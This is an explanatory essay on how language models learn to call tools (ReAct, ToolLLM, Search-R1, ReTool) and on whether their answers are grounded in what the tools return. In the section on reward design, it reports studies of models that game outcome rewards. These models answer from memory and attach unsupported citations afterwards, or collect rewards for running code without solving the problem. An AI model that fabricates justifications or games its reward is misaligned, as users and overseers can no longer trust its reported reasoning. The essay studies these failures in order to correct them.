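Toolformer uses the ordinary training objective, so the model is trained to predict every token on the annotated page, including the returns, even though a tool will supply these when the model is in use. Developers now usually exclude returns from the training loss, which is called masking. Lambert explains in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents* that they do this because the model should not learn to predict the external system.

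In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on Wikipedia text annotated with database lookups, masking the looked-up values to stop the models from memorising facts. Unlike Toolformer, which chose its own training calls, these models learned from calls added by a separate model trained on GPT-4o's examples.

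Zhao and colleagues switched off the database to test whether the facts were really stored there. In biographies written by a model with 382 million parameters, a score for the share of supported facts fell from 31.9% to 12.8%, slightly below the 14.0% scored by an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text without lookups. On a test of completing factual statements, the score fell from 58.1% to 38.5%, well below the ordinary model's 52.0%. The model depended heavily on what the database returned because training had discouraged it from storing the same facts itself. As a result, it has less knowledge of its own to use when a lookup fails, and probably less to help it notice a wrong entry.

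In *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) apply a subtraction like Toolformer's to the answers of models that are already trained. They hold a model's answer fixed, remove one tool's output from the transcript and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. They use these scores to shorten the list of tools the model chooses from. On one benchmark with 15 tools, this raised the accuracy of all eight models they tested, by between 3.8 and 25 percentage points. Correct and incorrect answers often produced similar rankings of the tools, which fits their description of the method as detecting which evidence a model relies on, not whether its answer is right.

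Deciding when to call a tool remains difficult. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) gave several models multiplication problems and a calculator. For four of them, the calculator corrected nearly every wrong answer and almost never made a right one wrong. But two of those four called it on every problem, including the ones they could solve alone. Another model, Mistral, didn't call the calculator on most of the problems where it would have helped.

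## How ReAct and ToolLLM alternate reasoning with tool calls

PAL's model writes its whole program before anything runs, and Toolformer's model makes at most one call per input, so neither can use the result of one call to decide on the next. ReAct's model can, because it alternates written thoughts with calls, following examples in its prompt. ToolLLM trains a small model to do the same with thousands of web services and lets it back out of a failed attempt. Many systems from 2025 and 2026 instead learn to alternate reasoning with calls through reinforcement learning, often with a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is right.

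### Thoughts as actions

Yao and colleagues start from the standard description of an agent, a system that acts repeatedly in some environment. At step t the agent has a context, which is the record of everything it has received and done so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Each o is an observation, such as a tool's return, and each a is an action. The agent's policy, π(aₜ | cₜ), gives the probability of each possible next action. For a model connected to Wikipedia, the set of actions A would normally contain only calls to Wikipedia. ReAct enlarges it:

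Â = A ∪ L

Here L is the set of all possible pieces of text, and an action âₜ from L is called a thought. A thought returns nothing and is only added to the context, so cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ).

A thought therefore matters only because it affects what the model writes later, but that effect can be large. In one run of a household game, the model was failing because one of its thoughts contained a false statement. After a person deleted the statement and added hints to a later thought, the model completed the task.

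Because L is unlimited, an agent would struggle to learn from scratch which thoughts are useful. Yao and colleagues avoided this by using a model that could already write sensible English, Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters. For their main experiments, they did not train it further and conveyed the method entirely through the prompt.

For HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct uses six randomly chosen training questions, each with a full transcript written by hand. For FEVER, which asks whether Wikipedia supports a claim, it uses three transcripts. The annotators typed their thoughts alongside each action. Adding more examples did not improve the results.

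In one example, the task is to find the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends into. The first thought sets out a plan. The first search returns a general description that doesn't mention the eastern sector, so the next thought is to look for that phrase in the article. The lookup leads to the High Plains, but a search for that name returns two different regions. The next thought is to use the one in the United States, whose article gives the range as 1,800 to 7,000 feet. The example shows the model how to plan and what to do when a search result doesn't contain the information it needs.

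In these transcripts every call follows a thought, a pattern Yao and colleagues call dense thought. They used sparse thoughts for tasks with many actions, such as the household game ALFWorld, where even an expert may need more than 50 steps. The ALFWorld examples contain thoughts only at a few useful points, such as when the player finishes one part of the task or works out where a lamp is likely to be. The model then determines when to write a thought.

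### The bridge question in ReAct

For the Wikipedia questions, the model has three actions:

- **search** takes the name of an article and returns its first five sentences, or five similar names if no such article exists.
- **lookup** takes a word or phrase and returns the next sentence on the page that contains it, like the find function in a browser.
- **finish** takes an answer and ends the run.

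Yao and colleagues knew that ReAct's search tools were much weaker than the best search systems of the time. They chose them to imitate how a person uses Wikipedia and to make the model reason its way to the right page.

The invented transcript below shows how the method could handle the bridge question. In a real run, the model writes the thoughts and calls, and the software adds the returns.

| Step | Thought | Call | Return |
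|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to find the year each bridge opened, then subtract. I'll start with the Brooklyn Bridge. | search: Brooklyn Bridge | The Brooklyn Bridge is a bridge in New York City. It opened on May 24, 1883. |
| 2 | The Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883. Next I need the Golden Gate Bridge. | search: Golden Gate | The Golden Gate is a strait connecting San Francisco Bay to the Pacific Ocean. |
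| 3 | This is the strait, not the bridge. I should search for the bridge. | search: Golden Gate Bridge | The Golden Gate Bridge is a suspension bridge in California. Construction began in 1933. |
| 4 | 1933 is when construction began. I need the year it opened. | lookup: opened | The bridge opened on May 27, 1937. |
| 5 | The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937. 1937 − 1883 = 54, so the answer is 54. | finish: 54 | |

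The search for "Golden Gate" returns the wrong page, but the model identifies the error from the result and searches again. The thought in step 4 also keeps the model from using 1933, although nothing guarantees that it will write that thought.

Both years come from Wikipedia, so a user can check them. But the model does the subtraction itself in step 5, because none of the three actions is a calculator. PAL did the subtraction exactly but took both dates from the model's memory. A developer could add a calculator to ReAct as a fourth action, and it would return 54. The model would still write the final answer, and the software accepts whatever it passes to `finish` without comparing it with what the tools returned.

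### Switching between search and memory

Yao and colleagues found that ReAct stuck closer to the facts, while chain of thought was better at structuring the reasoning. They therefore combined ReAct with self-consistency, in which the model writes several chains of thought for the same question, with some randomness, and the software takes the most common answer. They normally used 21 chains.

The ReAct paper tests two rules for switching between ReAct and sampled chains of thought. The first starts with ReAct and switches to the sampled chains if ReAct has no answer within seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER, limits chosen because more steps did not help. The second starts with the sampled chains and switches to ReAct if the most common answer appears in fewer than half of them. With 21 chains, the system would switch if that answer appeared ten times, but not if it appeared eleven times.

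Combining the two methods gave the best prompting results on both benchmarks, but it weakens the case that the answers are grounded. Under the first rule, the model answers from memory when the search has failed to produce an answer. The second rule treats agreement among the chains as a sign of knowledge, but a model can give the same wrong answer in all 21. On the bridge question, most of the chains would probably end with 54, so the system would never search.

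### How ToolLLM made its training data

A prompt with six examples can teach a model three Wikipedia actions, but it can't hold the documentation for thousands of web services. In 2023, openly available models such as Meta's LLaMA were also poor at calling tools. Qin and colleagues set out to train one of them to call tools better, using ChatGPT to produce nearly all the training data.

ToolLLM took its APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace where developers offer services such as weather reports and sports results. RapidAPI listed 10,853 tools, each containing one or more APIs, for a total of 53,190 APIs. After removing APIs that were broken or slow, or that returned useless output such as error messages, ToolLLM kept 3,451 tools with 16,464 APIs. It saved the documentation for each API, including its purpose, its parameters and an example of what it returns.

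ToolLLM picked the APIs first, then had ChatGPT write requests that they could help with. For requests involving several tools, ToolLLM took two to five from the same category or collection on RapidAPI, because tools picked at random were rarely related. ChatGPT received the documentation and three examples written by experts. It was told to write ten requests at a time, invent details such as company names, and avoid saying which API to use.

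Qin and colleagues discarded requests for which ChatGPT had listed APIs outside the sample. This left nearly 200,000 requests, each with a list of the APIs it called for. Working backwards from APIs to requests made these lists easy to obtain, but it also produced some contrived requests. In one example from ChatGPT's instructions, a user wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe and asks for cat facts, basketball news and a hotel in Houston for the party. A model trained on such requests may have had little practice with what people really ask for.

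ToolLLM also used the lists to train a retriever, a small model that proposes APIs for a new request. The retriever converts the request and each API's documentation into sequences of numbers, and training brings a request's numbers closer to those of the APIs it needs. It passes the five closest APIs to the main model, which decides which of them to call and can't call any others. MRKL's router does a similar job, but it makes the choice itself.

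### Searching through possible calls

ChatGPT also had to work out a sequence of calls for each request. At every step it wrote a thought, the name of an API and the arguments, and the software made a real call to the service. In early tests with ReAct, which follows a single line of steps, the model could get stuck after one mistake, for example by repeatedly calling an API in the same wrong way. Even GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, often failed to find a solution.

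Qin and colleagues therefore used depth-first search, a standard method for exploring a tree of possibilities. Each point in the tree is a state, consisting of the request and all the thoughts, calls and returns so far. The search works like this:

1. **Continue.** The model reads the current state and makes a call. The software adds the return, which creates a new state one level deeper.
2. **Finish or give up.** The model repeats this until it either submits a final answer or declares that it can't solve the task from where it is.
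3. **Back up.** If the model gives up, the software abandons that branch and returns to an earlier state.
4. **Try a different call.** The software shows the model what it has already tried from that state and instructs it to do something else. The search then goes deeper again from there.

Suppose the bridge question goes to a landmarks service with two APIs, one that finds a landmark's ID number and one that returns its details. The model searches for "Golden Gate", gets the number for the strait and requests its details. These don't include an opening date, so the model ends the attempt without an answer. The software goes back to the point before the search and shows the model its earlier attempt. This time the model searches for "Golden Gate Bridge" and gets the bridge's number.

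ToolLLM skips the ranking step in the standard version of this search, where the model proposes several calls at each state and ranks them before following the best. Ranking n proposals takes roughly n log n comparisons, each requiring a paid request to ChatGPT, and Qin and colleagues noticed that the first proposal was usually the best. They therefore had the model follow each call as soon as it proposed it. If the model never gives up, the result is the same as ReAct. When it does give up, it tries again, and this search solved more requests than repeated runs of ReAct at the same cost.

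Backing up restores the earlier text, but it cannot undo what a call did outside the model. This is harmless if the call only fetched a weather report, but not if it sent a message. The software also backs up only if the model gives up, so if the model misreads a tool's result and submits a wrong answer, the search stops.

### Shortening long returns

Web services often return far more text than a model needs. For each API, Qin and colleagues had ChatGPT decide which fields in an example return were unimportant. Whenever a return was longer than 1,024 tokens, the software removed those fields. If it was still too long, the software kept only the first 1,024 tokens.

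People who checked the results judged that the important information survived. However, ChatGPT chose the fields once for each API, before anyone knew what a particular user would ask, and a field that is usually irrelevant could hold the answer to an unusual question. The final cut then keeps only the first 1,024 tokens, whatever the rest contains. If the opening date of a bridge comes after that point, the model doesn't receive it and may answer that the service gave no date, or fill in a date from memory.

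Qin and colleagues kept 126,486 successful solutions and fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model, on them. They had to double the length of text the model could read, from 4,096 tokens to 8,192, to fit what the APIs returned. The resulting model, ToolLLaMA, came close to ChatGPT on their tests and could use APIs that were not in its training data when given their documentation. It learned by imitating the steps ChatGPT had taken.

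### Learning from the final answer

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReTool* that models trained by imitation often fail to generalise beyond their examples or to judge when a tool is needed. Reinforcement learning lets the model learn from its own attempts instead. Lambert points out that the reward arrives only after many steps, whereas when chatbots are trained from human feedback, each response gets its own score.

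*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a widely studied example of this for questions that need a search engine. It uses the same loop of reasoning and searches as ReAct, which ends when the model answers or reaches a limit. The prompt tells the model to reason whenever it gets new information, to search any number of times and then to answer, but contains no worked transcripts of the kind ReAct used. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a sentence saying that the action was incorrect and that the model should rethink.

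The reward compares only the final answer with the correct one:

r = 1 if the two match exactly, and 0 otherwise

One common way to learn from such a reward is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model attempts the same question several times. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and that of the others less likely.

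Take four invented attempts at the bridge question:

| Attempt | What the model does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Finds both opening years and answers 54 | 1 | +1 |
| B | Answers 54 from memory without searching | 1 | +1 |
| C | Finds 1883, mistakes 1933 for the second opening year and answers 50 | 0 | −1 |
| D | Finds nothing useful and guesses 52 | 0 | −1 |

The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives the advantages in the last column. Attempts A and B get the same credit, although only A used the search engine. Attempt C loses credit for everything the model wrote, including its correct search for the Brooklyn Bridge.

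Such misplaced credit tends to average out over many questions, because a type of search that often leads to right answers will appear more often in the successful attempts. But how strongly training encourages searching depends on the questions. If the model can't answer them from memory, only attempts like A succeed. On questions about famous bridges, the model has much less to gain from searching.

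ReTool applies a similar reward to mathematics, with +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and lets the model run Python in the middle of its reasoning. In a first stage, called the "cold start", the model learns to imitate written solutions in which Feng and colleagues replaced the manual calculations with code and its output. During reinforcement learning, the model receives error messages as well as successful results. Feng and colleagues gave no separate reward for code that runs, partly because a model might learn to collect that reward without solving the problem.

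By the end of this training, the model used code on nearly 98% of the problems, and its programs were almost five times as long as before. Its overall responses shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000 because programs replaced longer calculations. It also learned to fix its own code after an error message. None of these changes was rewarded directly, so the model must have learned them because they led to more correct answers.

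Other systems use slightly different training methods. Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, found that a fixed limit on tool calls made the model settle too early on a narrow set of habits, so they raised the limit from two to four during training. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, penalize a response if every piece of code in it fails. All of these systems mask the tool returns during training.

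Li and colleagues also noticed that reasoning models often checked the interpreter's results by hand. They added hints to the training examples that there was no need to doubt Python's calculations, while still encouraging the model to check the logic of its code. Skipping the checks on calculations saves time with a Python interpreter, which rarely gets a sum wrong, but accepting results unchecked would be risky with a search engine.

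In *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) still use ReTool's two stages and its reward. They found that stronger models more often check intermediate results and revise failed attempts, and that adding such behaviour to the training examples helped two of the three models they trained. *PRIOR* (2026) also rewards only the final answer, and gives the model tools for running code and zooming in on images.

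Some tasks, such as changing a booking, have no single correct answer. *SENTINEL* (2026) bases its reward on whether the interaction as a whole satisfied the user's request and the rules of the environment. The reward still depends on the outcome, but that includes what the agent changed.

### Tool calling in commercial models

Companies now build the loop into their models, so developers no longer need ReAct's handwritten examples. In *Introducing o3 and o4 mini*, its April 2025 announcement of two reasoning models, OpenAI explains that it used reinforcement learning to teach both models how and when to use tools. In the models' system card, which covers their abilities and safety, OpenAI describes tool use as part of the chain of thought. A model can crop an image, search the web or run Python and then carry on reasoning. Li and colleagues noted later in 2025 that OpenAI had not disclosed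 how it achieved this, so the reward it used in training may differ from those in the published research.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, describes the same exchange of calls and returns as OpenAI's guide. Either the developer's software or Anthropic's servers run the tool. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, each call contains the tool's name, its input and an identifier that links the call to its result. The software can also mark a result as an error to signal to the model that the call failed.

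In an example from Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*, a user asks for the revenue from 150 units at $50 each and how it compares with the monthly average. The model thinks once at the start and calls a calculator, which returns 7,500. It then queries a database, which returns 5,200, and reports that the revenue is 44% above average. With an option called interleaved thinking, the model can also reason after each result, much like ReAct's dense thoughts. In this example, no tool returned the figure of 44%. The model worked it out while writing the answer, as the model in the ReAct transcript does with its subtraction. The figure is correct, but a user would have to repeat the division to check it.

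### What the reward leaves unchecked

A reward for the final answer does not directly check any of the four links between a question and a grounded answer. The model can make a pointless call, receive a false return or ignore a true one, and still earn full credit if the answer is right. When the answer is wrong, the reward does not show which link failed. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) says the main challenge in designing rewards for search is that it is often unclear whether the search failed or the model failed to use what it found.

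One response is to reward the calls as well. *MATCH* (2026) describes several such designs, including one that gives separate credit for the tool's name, the names of its arguments and their values. *ARCHER* (2026) trains small models with a calculator and combines a reward for the right answer with a score for tool use. On problems that need the calculator, 60% of that score depends on whether the model's calls are consistent with what the calculator computes. On problems that don't need it, the model loses a fifth of the score for using the calculator.

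These rewards can create new problems. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) gives credit for covering all the necessary steps, which alone would encourage the model to make as many calls as possible, so it also penalizes excess calls. When no tool is suitable, it rewards the model only for making no calls. Rewards of this kind don't ensure that the final answer uses what the calls returned, and they need a reference list of correct calls, whereas an outcome reward needs only the correct answer.

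*Beyond Correctness* measured how well search models rewarded for their final answers used what they found. A language model judge decided whether each piece of reasoning that followed a search properly used the results. For a Search-R1 model on HotpotQA, the judge approved only 56%. On Natural Questions, which has simpler factual questions, the same model got 48% of the answers right and the judge approved 69% of its reasoning. Another model, DeSA-7B, got 47% right, so the reward would hardly distinguish between the two models, but the judge approved only 26% of DeSA-7B's reasoning.

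A low score means that a reader can't follow how the model got from the evidence to the answer. The model may still have used the search results, for example by taking a date from one without mentioning it in its reasoning. When the same researchers added rewards for each of these steps, the share of reasoning that properly used the results rose by about 14% compared with Search-R1, and accuracy also improved.

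Training on outcomes can also make grounding worse. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a model to search medical sources and then answer with a list of supporting claims, each citing a source. After imitation alone, 16.5% of the claims had no citation or cited a source that did not support them. Reinforcement learning on final answers raised accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but it also raised the share of unsupported claims to 31.8%. They conclude that the model had learned to answer from memory and add a justification afterwards. Their example of the danger is a model that recommends the right heart drug but claims it reduces events by 38%, when the trial found 14%.

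Their remedy is to give credit for a correct answer only if every claim passes a check:

R = r_acc · 1[r_faith > 0] + other terms

Here r_acc is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The second factor is 1 if a separate model judges that every claim follows from the source it cites, and 0 otherwise. The other terms include a penalty for searching too much, because a model could otherwise keep collecting sources until one happened to fit. With this reward, unsupported claims fell to 4.7% and accuracy stayed at 75.1%.

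Some improvement was to be expected, since the reward and the final test measure almost the same thing, although a different model did the judging. The result shows that a model can learn to support its claims without becoming less accurate. But the reward checks only whether a passage supports the answer, not whether the model relied on that passage to reach it. A model could still decide on an answer from memory, search for a passage that agrees with it and receive full credit.

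## What can be proved about tools and grounding

Some properties of a tool-using system can be proved from its design, without experiments. The most important ones depend on whether a program or the model produces the final answer.

| Method | Chooses the tool | Writes the arguments | Produces the final answer | Guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRKL | Router | Router | A module, if its output goes straight to the user; otherwise a model | The calculation is right | The router picks the right module and arguments, and no model rewrites the output |
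| PAL | Nobody (always Python) | Model, as a program | Python interpreter | The answer is what the program computes | The program states the problem correctly |
| Toolformer | Model | Model | Model | The model reads the return | The call works |
| ReAct | Model | Model | Model | The model reads the return | The call works |
| ToolLLM | Retriever proposes five APIs, model picks | Model | Model | The model reads the return, possibly shortened | The call works |

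Let f be the model, I the interpreter and q the question. PAL's answer is I(f(q)), the interpreter's output. Bai and colleagues describe the loop of reasoning and code as a growing record h, to which each step adds the model's code and the interpreter's result. The model then writes the final answer, f(q, h). Because even unlikely tokens normally keep some probability, the model can still write 50 after the interpreter returns 54.

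PAL's answer, by contrast, always changes when the interpreter's output changes, so its dependence on the interpreter doesn't need testing. This applies only to the computation, not to facts the model recalls, such as the two years in the bridge program.

### How much PAL's condition carries

Gao and colleagues conclude that PAL's answer is "guaranteed to be accurate, given the correctly predicted programmatic steps". That is true, but nearly all the difficulty is in predicting those steps correctly. PAL solved 72.0% of the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths. Python hardly ever gets a sum wrong, so apart from any mistakes in the answer key, PAL failed on the other 28% because the model wrote the wrong program.

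The calculator experiments by Karpas and colleagues show that, even with the same calculator, whether a model makes the right call can depend heavily on which operations it was trained on. After training only on addition, their model made the right call for 97% of multiplications but only 48% of divisions. After training only on division, it made the right call for 23% of multiplications.

A right answer doesn't prove that the program was right. A program that adds the number of bags to the number of apples in each bag gets the correct total of 4 for two bags of two, but gets 5 instead of 6 for three bags of two. Gao and colleagues faced this problem when they built a harder version of GSM8K with larger numbers. For most problems, they took a program that had given the right answer, put in a larger number and used the output as the new correct answer. They acknowledged that a wrong program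 can be right by coincidence, but found no such case in the 25 programs they checked by hand.

*MolLean* (2026), which presents a language for chemical reasoning whose steps a computer can verify, gives an example of a program that is correct but doesn't do what was asked. The instruction is to raise a molecule's QED, a score for how much it resembles a drug. The model writes a series of valid steps that lower the score, and the checker confirms that they do.

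Running without errors is a weak sign that code is right. Bai and colleagues had a trained model attempt 60 competition problems 16 times each, which gave 345 correct and 615 incorrect responses. In 36.0% of the incorrect responses, none of the code failed. Their figures imply that the answer was right just under half the time when no code failed, and about a quarter of the time when some did.

### Errors along a chain of calls

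When a task needs several calls, the conditions multiply. Suppose that a model writes correct arguments 95% of the time, the tool returns something true 97% of the time, and the model uses the return correctly 95% of the time. These rates are invented, but none of them looks alarming. The chance that one call succeeds is

0.95 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.875

and the chance that four in a row succeed is 0.875⁴, or about 59%. For ten calls it is 26%. To get four calls right 90% of the time, each of the three rates would have to be about 99.1%.

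The calculation assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic, because errors tend to cluster on hard questions. If calls always succeed on the easy half of the questions and succeed 75% of the time on the hard half, the average is still 87.5%, but four calls in a row now succeed 66% of the time.

Repair makes a bigger difference. Let p be the chance that a call succeeds and d the share of failures that the model notices. If it retries once after each failure it notices, with the same chance of success, each step succeeds with probability

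p + (1 − p) · d · p

With p = 0.875 and d = 0.5, each step succeeds 93% of the time, and all four steps succeed 75% of the time. If the model detects every failure, all four succeed 94% of the time. A loop such as ReAct's can therefore do much better than 59%, while PAL runs its program only once and cannot repair a failure.

So a great deal depends on d, which can't be high for every kind of error. A program that crashes produces an error message, and a search that returns an article about a strait is visibly wrong, but a plausible false date gives no such sign. *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (2026) proves a general limit of this kind for checkers that see only text. For example, a search engine could return 1883 for the Brooklyn Bridge in two possible worlds, with identical transcripts, though the year is right in only one of them. The checker must give the same verdict in both, so it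 is wrong in one. Even a more capable checker would need a further signal from outside, such as a second source. The theorem does not rule out cases where the text itself is enough, such as a complete mathematical proof.

In Bai and colleagues' data, 39.4% of the correct responses included code that failed. In about 5% of the correct responses, an earlier piece of code failed but the last one ran, which looks like successful repair. In 34.5%, the last piece of code failed, so the model must have taken the answer from an earlier result or worked it out itself. These responses count towards competence but are doubtful evidence of grounding.

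Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, prove what sounds like a more reassuring result, that the total distortion of information over T successive tool calls grows in proportion to T. They measure distortion by matching facts and comparing meanings. They also prove that, with high probability, a run strays from this trend by at most an amount on the order of √T. Together, these results rule out exponential growth. Tests with three small models fitted the prediction, and they found that returning to the source about every nine steps was enough to control the errors.

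The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities. In the example above, the expected number of failed calls also grows linearly, by 0.125 per call, while the chance of having no failures shrinks exponentially. Linear growth is reassuring if a few small errors are tolerable, but much less so if one wrong year ruins the answer, as in the bridge question.

### Lin and Xu's proof that tools add capability

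Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, give a formal argument for why tools help at all. It concerns a model's "support", a term from probability theory that has nothing to do with whether evidence supports an answer. To avoid confusion, call it the model's reach. For a problem x, it is the set of all transcripts y that the model has some chance of producing:

reach(p) = { y : p(y | x) > 0 }

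Since a model gives almost any text a tiny probability, Lin and Xu also set a minimum, ε:

reach_ε(p) = { y : p(y | x) ≥ ε }

Lin and Xu start from an earlier result about reinforcement learning, which they call the "invisible leash". A model learns from its own attempts, so training can never reward a solution the model has no chance of writing. In theory, then, training a text-only model changes how likely its existing solutions are but adds no new ones. Lin and Xu prove that a tool can add some. For some problems and some value of ε, the reach of a model with a tool includes everything within reach of the same model without one, and more.

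The proof has to show that the tool loses nothing and that it gains something. For the gain, Lin and Xu imagine a tool that assigns every input a random string of m binary digits, and always returns the same string for the same input. A model with the tool gets the string in one call. A model without it has to guess, and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If y* is a transcript that contains the string, then

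q(y* | x) = p(y* | x) · 2⁻ᵐ

where p is the model with the tool and q the model without it. With 20 digits, the guess succeeds about once in a million attempts. Any ε between the two probabilities then puts y* inside one model's reach and outside the other's.

The argument that adding a tool loses no solutions has a gap. Lin and Xu point out that a model with a tool can always choose not to use it, so it can still write anything the text-only model can. This works for the plain definition of reach, but their theorem counts only solutions the model writes with probability at least ε. Suppose ε is 1% and a text-only model writes a certain solution 1.2% of the time. If the same model with a tool makes a call in half its attempts, it may write that solution only 0.6% of the time, which would put it out of reach under the theorem's definition.

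Random strings are also far from ordinary problems, and a text-only model could in principle imitate a real program step by step. Lin and Xu's other theorem addresses this by counting tokens. A Python loop takes a few dozen tokens to write whether it checks a thousand numbers or ten million, while checking them in words takes at least one step per number. So for any limit on the length of a transcript, some problem is large enough that the program fits and the written-out version doesn't.

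This is convincing for the strategy of checking every number, but the theorem doesn't rule out a text-only model reaching the same answer with a different strategy. For example, the model can add up the whole numbers from one to ten million without a loop by using the formula n(n + 1)/2. The theorem also leaves out the interpreter's running time and applies only when the interpreter's output is short.

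### Testing the proof by repeated sampling

Lin and Xu tested the idea with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. With a large k, this is meant to measure whether a model can solve a problem at all, rather than whether it usually does. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to use Python, and compared it with a text-only version on three sets of competition problems.

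| Problems | One attempt: with Python | One attempt: text only | 256 attempts: with Python | 256 attempts: text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3% | 63.3% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 68.4% | 51.8% | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 51.3% | 35.9% | 82.0% | 68.4% |

The AIME sets have only 30 problems each, so the gaps at 256 attempts are just two and three problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Omni-MATH-512, a selection of 512 hard problems, is better evidence. The model with Python solved 15.4% of these problems that the text-only model never solved, and failed on 1.8%, about nine problems, that the text-only model had solved. The tool model therefore may not be able to solve every problem the text-only model can.

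Python helped even where there was little to compute. Lin and Xu had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate how far a standard algorithm could solve each problem. On the problems with the lowest ratings, the model with Python was about nine percentage points ahead of the model without it at 256 attempts. The model with Python often used code to test a conjecture before working on a proof.

Some of the advantage at one attempt may come from training, because the model with Python had gone through reinforcement learning, while Lin and Xu label the text-only model in this test simply as Qwen3-8B. This matters less at 256 attempts, since earlier studies found that reinforcement learning on text alone tends not to help there and can hurt. Bai and colleagues made the comparison without such training by prompting the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, either to reason in text or to use code as well.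 Pass@k was much higher with code on all four benchmarks, so the tool itself is likely responsible for much of the gain.

### Why the proof does not extend to grounding

Lin and Xu's first theorem holds even for a model whose answers never depend on what its tools return. Such a model could make every call it should, read every return and then answer from memory. Its transcripts would still contain random strings that a text-only model could almost never guess, so its reach would be larger than the text-only model's. The theorem is about which transcripts are possible, and a return is part of the transcript whether or not the model uses it.

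Lin and Xu's argument requires only that the text-only model couldn't easily have guessed what the tool returns, so they extend it informally to search engines, including ones with unpredictable results. The return doesn't have to be true, so a search engine that gave a random wrong year for each bridge would also meet the requirement.

Pass@k has a similar limitation, because it counts right answers no matter how the model reached them. A theorem about grounding would have to compare the answer with what the tool returned, or show what happens to the answer when the tool returns something different.

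### Checking answers against what tools returned

Some recent designs provide guarantees of the first sort. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) moves the check from the model to the software that displays the answer. Every value from a data source gets a record with an identifier. When the model states a number, it includes the identifier. The software then compares the number with the recorded value under a fixed rule, such as exact equality or equality after rounding, and visibly marks the number as verified if it passes. If the record gives the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.7%, the software marks 5.7 as verified, and marks 6 as verified only if the rule allows rounding to whole numbers.

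Solatorio proves that every marked number matches a record. The proof is short because the software adds the mark only after finding a match. The software ignores ticks and similar symbols in the model's text, so the model can't produce the mark itself. A number without a valid identifier can still appear unmarked.

The guarantee is narrow, as Solatorio acknowledges. It covers only numbers the model has tagged, and it doesn't ensure that the data are true, the reasoning is sound, or the model has cited the right record. Suppose the model writes that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1933 and cites the record for the start of construction. The number gets the mark because it matches the record, although the sentence is false. The answer 54 would get no mark unless the calculator's result had its own record.

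Other designs guard against invented calls. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software signs a receipt for each call with a secret key that the model can't access. If the model cites a call that never took place, the software can immediately detect that there is no valid receipt. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ties each claim to the exact passage it cites, the version of the source and the steps that led to it. The system detected 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to swap one of these for another. When the citations and the record of steps were kept separately, the check caught only 18% of cases in which a claim had been moved.

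A genuine receipt doesn't show that the passage supports the claim, and Hu and colleagues treat the two questions separately. Software can verify that a passage is authentic by exact comparison, but deciding whether it supports a claim takes judgement. Their best automatic judge accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims on one test set. Both checks also depend on the software having recorded the run accurately.

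Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *PEN-STACK*, measured the downside of such restrictions. Their tools for designing insertions into the human genome return either a value with its origin or an explicit statement that the value is unknown. They gave three models 40 design goals that required 240 quantities in all. Without tools or any warning, the models invented at least 97% of them. Telling the models not to invent values reduced this to zero for two models and to 5 of 240 for the smallest. With the tools, none invented any, but the two larger models obtained only 81% and 84% of the quantities through a tool, and the smallest 27%. Ali and colleagues conclude that grounding protects against fabrication without making a model more capable, which is the reverse of what Lin and Xu proved.

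### The limits of what evidence can certify

Even a perfect check that a tool's output supports an answer would not show that the output is true. *PAGR* (2026) proves that, in a system that derives new facts from retrieved ones, every derived fact is true if every source is correct and every rule of inference is valid. The proof goes one step at a time, since a valid rule applied to true facts gives another true fact. But mathematics can't show that the sources were correct. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) makes the same distinction. A checker that has only the answer and the evidence can, under certain conditions, certify that the answer stays within the evidence, but it can't certify that the answer is true.

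Where exact checks are impossible, some researchers use methods with a statistical guarantee, such as conformal prediction, which scores each claim in an answer and removes those below a threshold. Researchers choose the threshold using questions whose claims are already labeled, so that the remaining claims are all factual in at least, say, 90% of answers. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sets targets of 90% and 95% for questions that need several sources, and *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) limits how often an unsupported citation gets through.

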